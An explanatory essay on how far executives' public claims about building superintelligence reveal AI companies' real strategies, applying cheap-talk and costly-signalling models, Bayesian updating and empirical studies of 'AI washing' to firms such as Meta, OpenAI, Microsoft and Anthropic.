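# Reading corporate superintelligence rhetoric as evidence about lab strategy

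## What do executives claim, and what would it mean for them to mean it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds people at most intellectual work. Since 2025 the heads of several large technology companies have said that they are building it, or that it will arrive within a few years. These executives also raise money, compete for scarce researchers and negotiate with governments, so outsiders have reason to ask how much such statements reveal about the companies' plans.

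Meta was among the first companies to make superintelligence its stated goal. In *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "the rest of this decade seems likely to be the decisive period" for the technology. He was more definite in *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), writing that in "the next few years, people will be able to use superintelligence". Microsoft had meanwhile formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman wrote that the industry had passed "an inflection point on the journey towards superintelligence". Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, gave a speech on superintelligence in September 2025.

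OpenAI published its own statement, *Our principles*, on 26 April 2026. In it, chief executive Sam Altman warned of a future with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence". He also gave a belief in universal prosperity as the reason for "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Unlike most statements of this kind, this one connects a belief to an act that outsiders can check. But a person could believe in universal prosperity without expecting superintelligence soon.

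### What the words cover

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but companies define it differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's definition requires AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's requires AI that matches human performance at all tasks. Matching humans at all tasks is a much higher bar than matching them at most, and none of the three definitions specifies whether the human is an average person or the best expert alive. Fletcher and Khan call such definitions "political instruments" because the wording affects what observers measure and what the company can put off.

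Commercial agreements have changed the meaning of "AGI" further. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, its largest early backer, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces that clause through seven years of announcements. According to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024, the two companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors could claim. Under that definition, a popular product of modest ability could count as AGI, while a system that outperformed people at most work but earned little would not, even though it would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter.

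In October 2025 the companies gave the decision to an independent panel of experts. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this wording that the clause was dead, which is a natural reading.

Executives use "superintelligence" even more loosely. Suleyman first defines it as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, but then promises systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and work within limits. His leading example is a strong result in one field: a diagnostic system solved 85% of a medical journal's published case puzzles, while human doctors solved about 20% at best. Under the narrower usage, Microsoft could announce a medical superintelligence without having built anything that met his first definition.

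Zuckerberg uses "superintelligence" for an even wider range of things, from an agent that plans baking recipes for his daughter and orders the ingredients to a system that rewrites itself until it gets a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a reply to the essay by the software consultant Jeremy Daly, counts more than fifty uses of the word and no definition. Daly complains that Meta can then count any feature it ships as progress and leave anything its models cannot do to a future version. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to Altman, whose principles use both "AGI" and "superintelligence" without defining either. Executives who use the terms this way may still be sincere, since people often believe firmly in things they have not defined, but nobody can show that their claims are wrong.

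Recursive self-improvement can mean AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human help, and adds, "We are not there yet". It also reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still chose which problems to work on. A company can therefore truthfully say either that self-improvement is under way or that it has not happened, depending on which sense it means.

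### Belief, action and truth

People tend to confuse three questions about any such claim: whether the speaker believes it, whether the company acts on it, and whether it is true. Each needs different evidence. Private messages and sworn testimony help show what the speaker believes, while budgets, contracts and the use of chips help show how the company acts. Whether the claim is true depends on the technology.

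A company can act on a claim its chief executive doesn't believe, and the claim can still turn out to be true. In an invented case, the chief executive of Halden AI tells shareholders in 2026 that the company will have superintelligence by 2029. Privately, she doesn't expect it before 2045, and she chose the date because a competitor had named 2030. The board believes her and moves two thirds of the company's chips from serving customers to research. In 2029, Halden's system outperforms experts in nearly every field.

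Now suppose she fully believes in the 2029 date, but Halden's lenders want revenue at once, so the company keeps using its chips to answer customers' questions. Anyone who took her sincerity as a guide to what Halden was doing would be misled.

Not all three questions apply to every statement. "In the next few years" is a forecast, so it can turn out false. OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is an aim, so one can ask whether Altman holds it and whether the company pursues it, but events can't confirm it.

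Progress in AI is mostly evidence about whether executives' forecasts are true. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, responded to the news by warning that "superintelligence is arriving". A result of that size makes every company's forecast more plausible, so it does little to show which of them has staked its business on the forecast.

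### Four explanations for one announcement

If a company announced that it was building superintelligence and spent $100 billion on data centres, at least four explanations would fit. The differences between them are easier to see with some invented figures.

A lab has a superintelligence strategy if the main payoff of its plan depends on soon building AI far beyond today's. For example, a company might expect to earn back only $60 billion from ordinary AI products but see a one in ten chance of a $1 trillion prize. That chance is worth $100 billion on average, and without it the plan loses money. Anthropic may have such a strategy. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the American form of a prospectus, the legal document a company files before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz identified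 "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan.

Under an AI-services strategy, the company expects $130 billion from selling or using AI much like today's, and it would build the same data centres even if superintelligence were impossible. Anthropic has described a scenario in which this plan would be profitable. Model progress stalls, but existing tools keep spreading, so a firm of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, but a company with this strategy need not have a view on whether progress will stall.

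A defensive strategy means spending on AI mainly to avoid falling behind rivals. Here the company again expects only $60 billion back, but it would lose $50 billion from its existing business if a competitor pulled ahead, so the $100 billion is worth spending. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted Suleyman's new team as an attempt to catch up. Microsoft's earlier deal with OpenAI supports that reading, since it had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025). Suleyman, however, rejects talk of a race to AGI.

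The last possibility is that the claim is a financing story, made mainly to raise money or lift a share price. Such a claim may bring in money years before anyone can check it. Daly reads Zuckerberg's essay this way, calling it "a shareholder letter dressed up as a humanitarian manifesto". He cites Meta's accounts, which show costs up 55% in the latest quarter, the operating margin down from 43% to 31%, and free cash flow down to $784 million. He argues that Meta cannot justify that spending to shareholders with better advertising, but can justify any amount with the promise of a superintelligence for every person on Earth.

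The accounts show that Meta had a motive, but not that the motive produced the essay. Daly also notes that Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes. Shareholders therefore cannot remove him, and he needs their patience less than most chief executives do. A falling share price would still make it more expensive to pay staff in stock, though.

One company can fit several of these explanations at once. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement, which is a defensive reason to pursue superintelligence. Zuckerberg similarly argues that any lab which denies its AI substantial computing power for improving itself "will inherently fall behind". His essay also promises free assistants to billions of people, the kind of product an AI-services strategy would call for. The useful question is usually which motive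 would sustain the spending without the others. Readers cannot infer this from the $100 billion total, because all four explanations predict the same total.

### Who is listening

Public statements reach several audiences, and each has something different to give.

Investors can give money and time. OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more but found too little interest, so there are limits to how much money a company's story can raise. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, describes Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX pitching itself to investors as an AI-focused space company.

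Zuckerberg's essay makes a long list of requests to governments and regulators, which control permits, electricity, trade rules and the law on releasing models. He wants faster construction of power plants and data centres, continued limits on chip exports, looser restrictions on training data, and no fixed review period before a model's release. In exchange, he proposes that labs share unfinished versions of new models with the government. Daly observes that Meta's promises cost nothing today, while the permits, tax treatment and energy it would get have immediate value. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or by its proving false.

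Some recruits will accept a worse offer for a larger purpose. Suleyman closes his essay with a job advertisement that mentions a new cluster of chips and invites "brilliant, highly-ambitious and low ego" people to apply. Customers who expect a supplier to stay ahead have a reason to sign longer contracts. Rivals can give ground, follow, or agree to common rules. Zuckerberg asks other labs and cloud companies to commit most of their computing power to goals that people set, leaving a smaller share for AI that improves itself.

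Each of these audiences also hears what executives tell the others. A predicted date for superintelligence that excites investors may alarm regulators, and a reassurance meant for regulators may put off researchers who want to work at the frontier.

### The companies and their money

Four terms recur in accounts of what AI companies spend. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Capex, short for capital expenditure, is money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips; Lichtenberg reports that Meta forecast capex of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model for customers. A take-or-pay commitment is a contract that obliges the buyer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused.

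If superintelligence never arrives, a company that sells cloud computing, renting its machines to others over the internet, can rent out its spare chips. Meta is less able to do this. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, put Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in a single quarter and noted that Zuckerberg's essay never uses the word "advertising".

| Company | Owners | Main sources of money | Sells cloud computing? |
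|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private; Microsoft is a major shareholder | Private investors, sales of AI | No; Microsoft is its main cloud supplier |
| Anthropic | Public since November 2026; founders hold most votes | Share sales, sales of AI | No; rents from Amazon, Google and others |
| Google | Alphabet, a public company | Advertising, cloud | Yes |
| Microsoft | Public | Software, cloud | Yes |
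| Amazon | Public | Retail, cloud | Yes |
| Meta | Public; Zuckerberg holds most votes | Advertising | Not as a main business |
| xAI | SpaceX, public since June 2026 | SpaceX's share sale and revenue | Yes, reportedly to Anthropic |
| Alibaba | Public | E-commerce, cloud | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng | Began on the profits of Liang's hedge fund | No; sells access to its models |
| Moonshot | Founders and investors, including Alibaba | Investors, sales of AI | No; sells access to its models |

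The rows overlap because Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives their expected stakes after Anthropic's listing. Their shares generally carry no votes, and a company belonging to the founders was to hold 50.1% of the voting power. Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing AI, as Lichtenberg points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), passing the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

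SpaceX also both competes with Anthropic and supplies it. It owns xAI, which Musk founded to compete with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investors' newsletter, reports that xAI rents compute to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If investors believe Anthropic's claims about self-improving AI, Amazon and Google gain as shareholders, and a better-funded Anthropic can rent more machines from all three competitors.

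## When can talk tell an outsider anything?

A speaker who gains from exaggerating can still convey some true information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much, using a model with one speaker, one listener and one number that only the speaker knows.

### A speaker who wants a higher answer

Take Halden AI again, the invented company whose chief executive promised superintelligence by 2029. Let x stand for how central superintelligence is to Halden's plan. At 0, the plan would be the same if superintelligence were impossible, and at 1, superintelligence is its only source of profit. The chief executive knows x, but an investor thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The investor chooses a number, a, for how much to treat Halden as a superintelligence company. The investor loses (a − x)² and so wants a to match x. The chief executive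 loses (a − x − b)² and so wants a to exceed x by a fixed bias, b. She can say anything without penalty, and the investor cannot check it.

A chief executive cannot credibly communicate an exact figure here. If b = 0.1 and x = 0.5, she would say 0.6 to an investor who took her at her word. An investor who expected this would subtract 0.1 from whatever she said, so she would say 0.7. Each larger discount gives her a reason to exaggerate more, until no figure she names has a precise meaning.

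Vaguer statements can work. Suppose she can say only "superintelligence is one of our projects" or "superintelligence is the heart of our plan", and uses the weaker statement whenever x is below a threshold t. An investor who hears the weaker statement knows only that x lies between 0 and t, and does best by choosing the middle, t/2. After the stronger statement, the investor chooses the middle of the remaining range, (1 + t)/2.

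For this arrangement to last, a chief executive whose x is exactly t must not care which statement she makes. She wants the investor to choose t + b, so t + b has to lie halfway between the investor's two responses:

t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 1/4

This gives t = 1/2 − 2b. A chief executive with x below t prefers the weaker statement, and one with x above t prefers the stronger. The dividing point t must be above 0, so the bias b must be below 1/4. If b is larger, even a chief executive with no superintelligence plan prefers the stronger statement, so everyone makes it and the investor learns nothing from it.

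With b = 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3. The investor chooses 0.15 after the weaker statement and 0.65 after the stronger one, and a chief executive at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. So when the chief executive calls superintelligence the heart of the plan, the investor can rule out only the bottom 30% of the scale. Halden might be at 0.35, mostly a seller of AI services, or at 0.95. The weaker statement narrows the range much more, because an executive who wants people to overrate her plan has little reason to play it down. Wolitzky (2024) makes the related point in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that a speaker with an upward bias can credibly confess to the lowest possible value.

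Even two vague statements can make an investor's estimate much more accurate. An investor who heard nothing would always choose 0.5, with an average squared error of about 0.083. At b = 0.1, the two statements cut that to about 0.031, and the chief executive, asked before she knew x, would also prefer this arrangement to silence. At b = 0.2, the dividing point falls to 0.1, and the two statements cut the error only to 0.061. A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. At b = 0.05, three statements can work, with dividing points at about 0.13 and 0.47.

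Crawford and Sobel proved that informative talk in their model always takes this form, with the speaker revealing only which interval the number falls in. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' interests get closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

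A small bias makes informative talk possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the investor ignores everything the chief executive says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if her words are careless, the investor is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium. Anyone applying the model to real executives also has to guess the bias, b, which probably rises in the month before a share sale.

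Talk should also be more reliable about facts with only a few possible values, such as whether a company has begun building a particular data centre, than about matters of degree, such as how committed it is. In one of Wolitzky's examples, x can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, which makes complete honesty possible at b = 0.1. A chief executive at 1/4 wants the investor to choose 0.35. Telling the truth leads the investor to choose 0.25, which is closer to 0.35 than the 0.5 that would follow from a false claim of 1/2.

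Some executives may want the highest possible share price, whatever the truth. No single claim they make about the size of their ambitions can be informative, but a comparison sometimes can. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so praise for either good alone is uninformative. But by truthfully naming the better one, the seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An executive's ranking of research above products might be informative in the same way, but only if investors liked both rankings equally well, which seems doubtful while superintelligence attracts so much money. Wolitzky also questions how robust such results are, since they depend on a speaker who is exactly indifferent between the messages.

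### Two audiences at once

Executives rarely address only investors. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two situations holds and can talk to each of two listeners privately or to both in public. The model lets us compare a chief executive's private pitch to investors with the same claim in a public essay that regulators will also read.

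The table gives invented figures for Halden. Each figure is how much the chief executive gains if that audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. A negative figure means she would rather the audience believed the opposite.

| Halden's real situation | Investors | Regulators | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan depends on superintelligence | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Plan does not depend on it | −1 | +2 | +1 |

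In a private meeting with investors, a lab leader would claim to have a superintelligence plan whether or not she had one, so investors should ignore the claim. She would always deny it in a private meeting with regulators, so they should ignore the denial. In public she has to give both audiences the same answer, and telling the truth serves her better whether or not she has a plan. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants a high rating from bond analysts and low wage demands from its union, and so has reason to overstate its finances to the analysts and understate them to the union.

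A public claim that pleases investors and alarms regulators is therefore more credible than a private one under two conditions. For a company that has a superintelligence plan, investors' support must be worth more than the trouble with regulators. For a company without one, that trouble must outweigh what it could gain by fooling investors. The second condition fails if regulators are unlikely to act. It would also fail if fooling investors were worth 4 to Halden. The −1 in the table would become −4, the row's total would become −2, and a company without a plan would also claim one in public.

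Public talk can also be less credible than private talk. If Halden wanted the government to write rules that fit what it is actually building, the truth would be worth +1 with regulators in both situations, and Halden could brief officials honestly in private. But if a false claim were still worth 4 with investors, officials would learn nothing from a public statement, because Halden would have a reason to lie when investors were listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and give another example in summit meetings between heads of state, where negotiating in public might produce only posturing.

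In their two-situation model, a speaker who has reason to be honest with each audience separately will also be honest with both together. McLean's master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008), found that this can fail when the speaker has three possible types. The speaker can then convey credible information to each audience in private but none to both in public. Battaglini and Makarov's laboratory experiment, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, gives some support to the broader idea that audiences affect each other's communication with the speaker. It found that adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the first.

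Regulatory action can discourage labs from being candid about their capabilities as well as their ambitions. A commenter on *American government takes down Claude Fable*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argued that government action against a model gives every lab a reason to understate what its models can do, or to test them less. This is speculation about motives, but we would expect it from the theoretical model.

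Farrell and Gibbons also show why a speaker might prefer to be vague. A manager with one promotion to give may want to keep both candidates at the firm. If each is hopeful enough to stay while the outcome is uncertain, any honest announcement will make one of them leave. Halden's chief executive is in the same position if investors will buy shares when they see an even chance of superintelligence, and regulators will leave the company alone when they see an even chance that the talk is empty. By staying vague, she keeps the investors buying and the regulators away. That would explain some of the undefined uses of "superintelligence" by Altman, Zuckerberg and Suleyman, though people are often vague for no strategic reason.

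### What makes a cost informative

Some statements fall between cheap talk and expensive acts because they carry a penalty if they are false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and, at the other, information that a speaker can withhold but cannot falsify. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, modelled a speaker who can both talk freely and send a second message that carries a penalty for misreporting. A chief executive who gives interviews and signs legal filings is in roughly that position.

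Economists' main account of costly signals comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In its example, an employer cannot tell apart two kinds of worker, one producing 1 unit of value and the other 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

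Suppose the required amount is 1.5 units. A less productive worker who studied would earn 2 and spend 1.5, leaving 0.5, so they do better to skip studying and take the wage of 1. A more productive worker who studies spends only 0.75, leaving 1.25, so they do better to study. Only the more productive workers get the education, which confirms the employer's belief. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units gives the same result, even if education doesn't make anyone better at the job.

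The two groups choose differently because education costs them different amounts. If it cost both the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma. Similarly, a $100 billion data centre is a poor signal of a superintelligence strategy if a company that sells cloud services would gladly build the same one even without one. A much cheaper decision could be a good signal if it would hurt a company without such a strategy. Spence also noted that people can send a signal without thinking of it as one, as a company does when it assigns its chips according to its own plans.

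Political scientists borrowed the idea to study threats between governments. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat believable. They can tie their hands, so that they will suffer only if they back down, usually from the anger of voters who heard the threat. They can also sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but he acknowledged the puzzle that this logic does not hold in every real case.

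### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noticed that Fearon's two types differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these two properties gives four types, and Quek called the two missing ones "installment costs" and "reducible costs". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

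| Mechanism | When the company pays | Does following through change the cost? | Example from an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it backs out | A published safety commitment |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Training a model that never goes on general sale |
| Installment costs | Later | No | A take-or-pay contract for compute |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: following through earns some of the money back | A cluster of chips for training the company's own models |

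Anthropic's safety commitments are a case of tying hands, because critics and customers can hold the company to them. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Anthropic has since changed one of them. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, accused it of dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The threat of such criticism should have made the commitment binding, but Anthropic was evidently willing to accept it.

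Anthropic's spending on training Claude Mythos Preview is at least partly a sunk cost. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public because of its cyberattack abilities. Selected partners got access, so Anthropic may have recovered some of the expense. The decision to withhold the model may be more revealing than the training bill, because a company that lives by selling AI services loses its best product, whereas a company that mainly wants to build stronger AI can still use the model in its own research. But Anthropic's stated reason, giving defenders time to prepare, is enough to explain the decision without any theory of its strategy.

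Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for compute. This would be an installment cost if the contract obliges Anthropic to pay for machines it leaves idle. Quek separates installments that the sender cannot escape from those it might later refuse to pay, and thinks the second kind may need a further commitment to support it. An outsider would therefore want to know how easily Anthropic could cancel the contract.

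Microsoft's cluster for its superintelligence team, which Suleyman mentioned in his appeal to recruits, is closest to what Quek calls a reducible cost, one the sender can recover only by doing what it threatened or promised to do. Microsoft pays for the chips first and gets value back by training its own models on them. But it could also get value back by renting them to cloud customers, which weakens the signal.

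CSET's examples concern responsible behaviour more than strategy. They include public commitments to test models, spending on test facilities, tools that track how data centres use AI chips, and investment in interpretable models.

Quek also tested how convincing people find each type. He gave 1,707 American adults a story in which one country threatens another with war over territory, and set the cost of the threat at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Respondents rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. A cost of 10 raised the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27 for sunk costs and from 4.45 to 4.91 for tied hands, but a cost of 2 did not raise either. Installment costs did not reliably raise the rating, even at 10. Only reducible costs raised it at both levels, from 3.11 with no cost to 4.04 at a cost of 2 and 4.95 at a cost of 10.

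These ratings measure how believable a threat seems to survey respondents, not how often real threats are carried out. Scores for the free threats also ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on the wording, so comparisons between the four types are less reliable than comparisons within one. The finding about small costs is still useful for reading company announcements, because a token payment may persuade people no better than a free statement.

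### Weighing the evidence with numbers

In Spence's account, an employer who hires someone revises probabilities in light of new information. An outsider can treat a company's behaviour the same way, multiplying the odds of one explanation over another by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more probable the behaviour is under the first explanation than under the second.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a company is equally likely to have a superintelligence strategy or an AI-services strategy. Suppose also that 90% of companies with a superintelligence strategy would publicly claim to be building superintelligence, and that 70% of companies with a services strategy would too, because the claim is easy to make and attracts investors.

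| Evidence | Chance if superintelligence strategy | Chance if AI-services strategy | Likelihood ratio | Probability of superintelligence strategy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| The company makes a public claim | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 56% |
| It raises its capex | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 59% |
| Most of its compute goes to research | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 85% |

The claim raises the odds from even to about 1.29 to 1, or 56%. Rising capex is even weaker evidence, because a company that expects growing demand for its AI services would also build data centres. How the company uses its compute is stronger evidence, because a company with a services strategy needs most of its chips for customers. On its own, this evidence would have moved the probability from 50% to 80%.

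Silence would have been stronger evidence than the claim. By the same figures, 10% of companies with a superintelligence strategy would stay silent, against 30% of those with a services strategy, so silence would lower the probability that a company has a superintelligence strategy from 50% to 25%. Similarly, in the cheap-talk model, an admission of low ambition narrowed the range more than a boast did.

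Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows the company's strategy, and often they won't be. If two newspapers report the same leaked document about a company's research spending, they supply one piece of evidence, and counting it twice would raise the 85% to 96%.

The result also depends on the starting probability and the ratios. An outsider who initially put the chance of a superintelligence strategy at 20%, and accepted every other number in the table, would end at 59%. If the shares for compute were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, someone starting from even odds would end at about 68%. Writing the numbers down helps two people who disagree find which figure they dispute, even if the numbers are inaccurate.

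### When costly acts mislead

Companies can stage expensive actions as well as speeches. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, proposes asking how hard it would be for an AI developer to send a given signal without doing what it stands for. A company can announce a huge chip order that it has the right to cancel, or give an existing product team a grander name. Rosenstock also warns that a signal can become unreliable once people know how others use it. If investors began to reward a high research share of compute, companies would have a reason to count the training of ordinary products as research, and the ratio of 4 in the table would shrink.

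Someone else may also bear the cost. Suppose Halden's chief executive announces that superintelligence is near, investors give Halden $10 billion because they believe her, and Halden spends it on data centres. If the bet fails, the new investors lose most of the money and she may lose little. Because the speech raised the money, the spending adds little evidence beyond the speech itself. It would be stronger evidence if she had put in her own fortune, or if Halden had cut a profitable product to free the money.

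One costly act can also fit several explanations, and comparing only two hides this. Suppose that 60% of companies with the defensive strategy would also put most of their compute into research because their rivals do. If the superintelligence, defensive and services strategies start out equally likely, evidence that most compute goes to research puts them at 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. Better evidence would distinguish the superintelligence strategy from the defensive one, for example by showing what the company did when a rival cut its research.

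Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examined how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that the prize from such AI could be so large that an aggressive government would accept almost any sacrifice to appear restrained until it had the technology. The same reasoning applies to a lab that promises regulators it will stop at some level of capability. If the lab expects a trillion-dollar prize beyond that level, the threat of bad press or an ordinary fine is unlikely to make it keep that promise.

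Patell and Guest also point out that intentions change, as leaders leave or come to see their position differently. A costly act is evidence of a company's plans at the time. Microsoft once accepted a clause in its deal with OpenAI that barred it from pursuing AGI alone. Anyone who took that as a lasting sign of modest aims would have been surprised when Microsoft later formed a superintelligence team.

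Outsiders can misjudge how much a signal costs the company that sends it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from firms elsewhere, and that some signals are unintentional. A $10 billion contract could bankrupt a young lab but have little effect on the finances of a company funded by advertising or cloud computing, so the contract's likelihood ratio depends on which company signs it.

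## How well has corporate AI talk predicted what companies then did?

Economists have compared what executives tell investors with what their companies do afterwards, across thousands of listed firms. Companies whose executives announced higher spending on buildings and equipment tended to spend more, but those whose executives began talking more about AI did not go on to hire more AI staff. There are too few AI labs for this kind of statistical comparison, so the evidence on them comes from individual claims with dates attached.

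### Statements about planned spending

Much of this research relies on earnings calls, the quarterly calls in which a listed company's executives present results to investors and take questions. In *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, Jha, Qian and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to estimate from 74,429 call transcripts how much each company expected to raise or cut its capital spending, and turned the answers into a score. The transcripts covered 3,863 companies between 2006 and 2020. For companies that also appeared in a Duke University survey asking finance chiefs about their investment plans, the score and the survey answers agreed closely.

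The score predicted capex for the next nine quarters. When it rose by one standard deviation, capex in the next quarter was higher by 0.055 standard deviations. That effect is small, but it is about two thirds as large as the effect of a company's market value relative to the cost of its assets, which economists normally use to predict investment. Over nine quarters, the extra spending came to 0.51% of the company's assets, or $51 million for a company with assets of $10 billion. The result held when Jha and colleagues compared each company with its own past and allowed for its cash flow and earlier capex. The executives were therefore giving investors information that was not already in the share price or the accounts.

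ChatGPT's training data might have included what the companies went on to do. Jha and colleagues tested for this by scoring calls from late 2021 to 2022, after the training data ended, and by removing names and dates from the transcripts. The results held in both tests.

The score predicted best for companies that were small, had early-stage products, or operated in competitive markets, where outsiders have little other information. A young AI lab fits that description better than Microsoft does.

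### Talk about AI

AI washing means claiming more AI capability or investment than a company has. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, looked for it among 721 American companies between 2016 and 2024. Li had ChatGPT sort the passages that mentioned AI in the prepared remarks that open each earnings call. Only passages about AI work that the company was already doing itself, with staff who had AI skills, counted as "talk". The talk score was the share of the remarks made up of AI terms. For "action", Li used employees' résumés to calculate the share of a company's jobs with AI terms in their descriptions.

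Li found that companies that talked more about AI than others also tended to have larger AI workforces later. This is partly because large, rich firms do more of both. When Li compared each company with its own past, a rise in AI talk did not predict a rise in AI jobs at any point in the next two years. An investor can therefore learn something from which of two companies talks more about AI, but learns almost nothing about a company's future hiring from an increase in its AI talk.

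The timing of the talk may explain part of this. Li kept only statements about work already under way, and a company may hire its AI staff before its executives mention them, in which case the talk cannot predict the hiring.

That would not explain why the link between AI talk and AI hiring weakened, though. Before 2019, companies that talked more about AI went on to hire more AI staff. Few firms mentioned AI on earnings calls then, but by mid-2024 about a fifth did. As in the cheap-talk model, a claim becomes less informative as more companies make it without the substance to back it.

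Li also found a financial motive for talking about AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more at companies whose chief executives gained most from a rising share price than at those whose chief executives gained least, while the share of AI jobs rose by less than 0.1 more. Companies that talked more about AI had slightly higher share prices in the days around the call, but those that talked without hiring did worse over the following nine months to a year.

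*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) found a similar gap among about 2,300 listed companies in China from 2018 to mid-2025. Its talk score starts from how often AI terms appear in company reports and investor presentations, and rises if an AI model that can read images judges that a company's charts do not support the text. Its action score combines the share of new patents that protect inventions rather than minor designs, spending on software and data that the company records as an asset, and the share of pay that goes to technical staff.

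Companies that talked more about AI also did more, but a rise in one company's talk did not predict a rise in its action over the next four quarters. Among companies short of funding, more talk was followed by slightly less action. The largest of these effects was only 0.022 standard deviations.

The study's design may make the gap between talk and action look wider than it is. Wen and Guo counted exaggeration toward the talk score, so a high score partly reflects overstatement they had already identified. Their action score mostly measures general technical investment, so a factory that bought useful AI tools from a supplier might score low.

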